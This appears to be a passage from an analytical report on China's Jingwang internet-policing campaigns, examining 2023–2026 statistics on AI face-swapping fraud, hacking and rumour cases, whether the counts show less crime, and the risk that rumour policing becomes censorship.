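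The tests and rules don't protect people from fake calls. Jiang said police look for warning signs such as frequent video calls from strangers, silent calls that record whoever answers, and video requests from abroad. Local forces then try to warn the likely victims. The national anti-fraud app can also check a suspicious recording for traces of AI. The financial regulator advises people to ask the caller something only the real person would know, or to contact that person another way, which Guo did only after sending the money.

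## What have the campaigns reported since 2023, and do the results show less crime?

The ministry does not seem to have updated its August 2023 count of 79 face-swapping cases. Since then, AI has come up in individual cases, in general warnings and, in 2026, in a count of rumour cases.

### From 2023 to 2025

In November 2023 the ministry held a press conference on hacking. Police had investigated 2,430 hacking cases and caught 7,092 suspects since 2022, according to Global Times' *2,430 hacking crimes investigated; 7,092 suspects arrested since 2022, effectively safeguarding cybersecurity* (2023). The ministry also released ten typical cases from Jingwang, including a face-check attack. A group in Guangdong province bought personal information online, used foreign AI software to turn it into face videos, and registered accounts in bulk on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Police in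 Shantou found the first clue in May 2023 and caught seven people on 5 July. The case involved more than 10,000 accounts and over 600,000 yuan.

Police caught the seven a month before the August press conference, so the Shantou case may be one of the 79. The ministry presented it as hacking, but police in Jiaozhou treated nearly the same method as a personal-information crime. Face-check attacks can therefore fall under at least two of Jingwang's usual categories, and results that don't list face-swapping separately may still include cases of it.

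A full-year total for Jingwang 2023 is hard to find. By the end of that year, the ministry was planning a year-long campaign against online rumours in 2024, according to China Services Info's *Ministry acts against 34,000 illegal online accounts*.

Rumours were the largest reported category in the Jingwang 2024 results. Jiang Chenglong (2025), in *Ministry cracks down on online rumormongers*, reported 119,000 cases, including 42,000 on rumours, 8,000 on online abuse, 7,000 on personal data and 1,000 on paid manipulation of opinion. More than half of the cases fall outside these four groups, and none of the reported figures is for AI. The rumour case described in most detail did not require AI. A blogger bought homework booklets and staged a video in which a restaurant worker in Paris returned homework supposedly belonging to a pupil called Qin Lang. Web users then tried to find the child,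 who did not exist.

In January 2025 a ministry spokeswoman said that telecom fraud groups were using AI, blockchain and virtual currency to upgrade their tools (China Daily, 2025). She was not reporting a Jingwang result.

A total for Jingwang 2025 is not readily available, though one may exist. The ministry reviewed the year at a press conference on 8 January 2026, and CCTV's *我国社会稳定态势巩固 公安政务服务效能提升* (2026) mentions Jingwang without a case count. Police opened 12.8% fewer criminal cases in 2025, but that figure covers all types of crime.

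### The 2026 announcements

On 9 July 2026 the ministry reported 1,900 hacking cases and 8,000 rumour cases so far that year. Police had also tested the security of more than 1,500 AI applications and found over 30,000 risks, which the operators then fixed, according to Legal Daily's *今年以来全国公安机关共查处网络谣言案8000余起* (2026). Legal Daily describes these only as information-security risks, so they may have little to do with face-swapping.

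Two weeks later Jiang Guoli, the head of the criminal investigation bureau, answered a question about face-swapping and deepfakes at a State Council press conference on the start of the new five-year plan. Jiang described three kinds of AI crime but gave figures only for rumours. Police handled more than 170 cases of rumours made with AI tools in the first half of the year and penalised over 190 people, according to Science and Technology Daily and The Beijing News, which both covered the answer. Jiang did not tie these figures to Jingwang.

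The rest of the answer was mostly about prevention. Police inspected AI services more than 600 times in the half-year and took enforcement action over 30 times, ranging from warnings to closure. The police system that looks for suspicious call patterns also flags repeated collection of someone's face images within a short time. The detection tool in the national anti-fraud app accepts videos and pictures as well as recordings. Jiang said the ministry was also working on a security review system for AI and on standards for synthetic images. He gave no results for any of these measures, such as how many people had used the detection tool or how many scams the warnings had stopped.

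The Jingwang 2026 results of 17 September cover more than 36,000 cases. The Ministry of Public Security gave figures for seven kinds of offence:

| Offence | Cases |
|---|---|
| Online rumours | 11,000 |
| Stolen personal information | 4,100 |
| Hacking | 3,900 |
| Online abuse | 2,500 |
| Paid manipulation of opinion | 190 |
| Advertising for gambling, pornography and fraud | 150 |
| Fake official websites and apps | 40 |

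None of the seven categories is for face-swapping or voice cloning. The ministry mentioned AI only in connection with rumours, saying that people use it to make them and that the ministry's detection research should help with this.

None of the ten typical cases involves AI impersonation. The closest are two conventional frauds. In Beijing, two people who ran a video account staged a scene in which a scooter rider hits a blind woman and then scolds her. In Gansu province, a gang set up fake education websites and sold forged degrees. The other eight cases involve online abuse, extortion, stolen data and hacking.

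The cybersecurity bureau's list of 24 November focused on AI-related rumours. Zhang's report links the ten cases to Jingwang 2026. Police took criminal compulsory measures in three of them: the fake collapse of a glass bridge, a fake flood at a Guangzhou night market, and a man surnamed Han who made pictures and videos of himself in police uniform. The other seven cases ended in administrative penalties, including those of a fan who forged an entertainer's social media post and a person who invented a story about a swapped exam paper. Only the livestream seller Xing used AI to appear as another real person.

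### Cases outside the campaign figures

Xing was far from alone. On 6 November the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced that platforms had removed 47,000 items and acted against 3,961 accounts in a drive against AI imitations of public figures. Some accounts copied celebrities' faces or voices to sell goods, and others made up stories about their health, according to its *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题* (2026). The regulator described no police cases. If platforms deal with most imitations by closing accounts, police figures will include very few of them.

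A recent court case in Hangzhou shows that attacks on face checks have continued too. Two people surnamed Zhang and Wang got photos and identity details through a foreign social app, made videos that passed liveness checks, and logged in to other people's shopping accounts. They sold the delivery addresses and shopping-cart contents they found, and passed real-name checks for paying customers. The court ruled that they had violated many people's rights over their personal information and harmed the public interest, according to China National Radio's *能点头、会眨眼，却不是真人！* (2026). The radio report does not mention Jingwang.

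The change in the published AI counts, from face-swapping in 2023 to rumours in 2026, is weak evidence of a change in crime. The two figures come from different parts of the ministry, and each may reflect the occasion on which it was published more than any trend in crime. The August 2023 press conference was about personal information, so stolen faces were an obvious topic. In 2026 rumours were the largest category in the campaign, although the 170 AI cases were only about 2% of the 8,000 rumour cases reported in early July.

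### Do the case counts track crime?

Online crime seems, at first sight, to have fallen sharply since 2024. The last column of the table below assumes police kept handling cases at the same rate after 17 September 2026.

| | 2024 | 2026, to 17 September | 2026, full-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Jingwang cases | 119,000 | 36,000 | 51,000 |
| Rumours | 42,000 | 11,000 | 15,000 |
| Online abuse | 8,000 | 2,500 | 3,500 |
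| Personal information | 7,000 | 4,100 | 5,800 |

But police ran a special campaign against rumours in 2024, so they were looking harder for them that year. By this estimate, rumour cases fell by more than 60% and personal-information cases by less than 20%, which would fit a change in police priorities. The ministry may also have changed which cases it counts. If the 2024 total included the kind of company violations now counted under Huwang, a fairer comparison would add Huwang's 38,000 cases for 2026. The combined full-year rate would then be about 104,000, not far below the 2024 total.

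The hacking figures for 2026 are an even better reason for caution. The count more than doubled in ten weeks, from 1,900 on 9 July to 3,900 on 17 September. Police had handled about 70 hacking cases a week before that period and handled about 200 a week during it, while rumour cases stayed at about 300 a week throughout. Hackers are unlikely to have suddenly become three times as active. Police may have finished several large investigations at once, or the September count may be broader, since it covered "hacking cases" and the July count covered "hacking crime cases". Either way, the count is a poor measure of how much hacking there is.

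Face-swapping crime is even harder to measure because a person whose photo a gang used to register a Douyin account may never know, whereas a person who loses 80,000 yuan to someone posing as their grandson will probably go to the police eventually. The number of face-check cases therefore depends heavily on how hard police and platforms look, and an increase could reflect better detection.

The Hangzhou case also gives some reason to think that attacks have become easier. Zhang Xiaohan, a researcher at Fudan University, told China National Radio that over the past two years AI videos had become good at reproducing the movements and coloured-light reflections that liveness checks test for. Platforms also struggle to run their most complex checks on every login because of the cost. According to the radio report, such attacks used to require a professional gang but now need only a phone and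 open-source tools. Gao and colleagues, the Beijing police authors, wrote in their 2025 article that police had encountered crimes using AI since 2015 and that these had increased every year. Their claim covers AI crime in general, but it is the closest any police source comes to describing a trend.

Prosecutions would be a somewhat firmer measure, because a prosecutor has to think the evidence will stand up in court. Prosecutors charged 2,641 people with infringing personal information in the first half of 2026, according to China Daily. Police caught more than 12,000 suspects for that kind of crime in 2024, or about 6,000 per half-year. The years differ and cases take time, but many of the people in the campaign totals probably never go on trial.

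### The fall in telecom fraud

The best evidence of less crime comes from telecom and online fraud. In June 2026 Zhu Lei, a deputy director of the ministry's criminal investigation bureau, said that cases had fallen year on year for eight consecutive months since October 2025. *Telecom and online fraud cases fall for eight consecutive months* (Yang, 2026) gives neither the monthly numbers nor the size of the fall.

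The number of solved cases has also fallen. Police solved 391,000 in the first eleven months of 2023, according to Xinhua's *China solves nearly 400,000 telecom, online fraud cases in 2023* (2024), and 258,000 in all of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China solves 258,000 telecom, online fraud cases in 2025* (2026). The monthly average fell by about 40%. The drop alone could mean that police solved a smaller share of cases, but together with Zhu's statement it makes a real decline in fraud fairly likely.

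Reports of the same announcements differ on how much fraud-linked money police froze in 2025. Xinhua's English report gives 21.7 million yuan, while China Daily's *Nation ups ante against telecom fraud* gives 217.07 billion. The smaller figure is very probably a translation error, because police stopped 3.37 million yuan in the Fuzhou case alone, and 21.7 million would average only 84 yuan per solved case.

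Even a real decline in fraud would be weak evidence of a decline in face-swapping or voice cloning, because Zhu's figures cover every method. Zhu said that ten common types of scam made up 85% of cases, with fake rebates the most common and fake investments the most costly. These types are defined by the story the victim hears, so a fraudster could use a false face or voice in several of them, such as online dating scams or the impersonation of law enforcement officers. AI fraud could also grow quickly with little effect on the total. If it had risen from 100 cases to 1,000 in 2025, it would still have equaled only 0.4% of the number of fraud cases that police solved.

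It is also unclear how much Jingwang contributed to the decline. Zhu credited investigation, industry regulation, public education and other measures since 2025, and said China had worked with its neighbours to clear large fraud compounds in Myanmar and Cambodia. That work is largely separate from Jingwang, which the cybersecurity police lead.

### The case for going after the whole chain

The ministry's slogan for Jingwang 2026 includes "whole-chain" enforcement (全链打击), which means pursuing the people who supply data, software and accounts as well as those who commit the final crime. One supplier can equip thousands of offenders, so stopping one may prevent far more crime than catching a single fraudster. In one of the September cases, a man surnamed Yin in Jinan wrote software for breaking into phones, and resellers sold more than 4,000 copies. In another, police in Wenzhou caught people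 leaking shoppers' data from inside delivery and e-commerce businesses.

Much of the chain behind face-check attacks is beyond the reach of police. Xinhua reported that the Jiaozhou gang's use of foreign servers and cryptocurrency made the investigation harder. Earlier arrests also did not end the trade. Police caught the Shantou group in July 2023, and by June 2026 they had caught the Jiaozhou gang, which used nearly the same method on a larger scale. Two cases are too few to establish that the trade grew.

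Local police told Xinhua they were trying to move from solving crimes to preventing them by checking high-risk platforms and industries. Hu Changlong, a law professor at Shandong University, recommended better forensic laboratories, tools for detecting AI fakes, and permanent cooperation between police and internet companies. The last proposal fits the attacks best, because a platform that fixes its face check stops every gang using the same trick, including those police can't find.

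It is also routine work, which campaigns may neglect in favour of the quick, visible effects that the 2013 article in *Twenty-First Century* described. Jingwang now runs every year, so there is no period without a campaign in which to check whether crime stays low. The ministry could still publish figures that measure crime better than its case totals do, such as victims' losses to AI impersonation or the share of fake videos that get past major platforms in repeated tests.

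### Rumour policing and speech

Rumours are the largest category in the 2024 and 2026 results, and the one where policing comes closest to censorship. Officials justify this policing by saying that false reports frighten people and disrupt public order. When the ministry announced the 2024 campaign, an official cited invented stories about terrorists attacking a subway and a doctor stabbed to death in a Beijing hospital, according to China Services Info. The fake videos in the November list are similar. People near the Guangzhou night market could reasonably have panicked at pictures of floodwater almost as high as the power lines.

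Critics worry about what happens to true reports on the same subjects. HRIC (2026), the monthly digital rights report of the advocacy group Human Rights in China, describes heavy censorship after a dam breach and floods in Guangxi that killed more than 26 people. Posts on WeChat asked why the dam had failed only a year after a costly safety upgrade, and then disappeared. HRIC does not discuss Jingwang or say that police punished the writers. But the ministry's September paragraph on rumours mentions accidents and disasters first, so the campaign and the censorship involve some of the same subjects.

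HRIC also cites research finding that China's technical standards for generative AI treat departures from Party-approved accounts as a security risk. If police used similar standards when they tested the 1,500 AI applications, some of the 30,000 risks could be political content rather than technical flaws.

The examples the ministry publishes do not settle the matter, because the ministry chose them and they represent a small part of rumour policing. Most of the November cases are plain inventions that few people would defend, such as a fake bridge collapse. It is fairly easy to establish that a video is synthetic, but much harder to judge a written claim about a death toll or an official's conduct while the facts are still coming out, especially when the authorities also control much of the reporting. About 98% of the rumour cases in the first half of 2026 seem to have involved no AI, and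 the ministry has not said how many of those were deliberate fabrications or honest mistakes.
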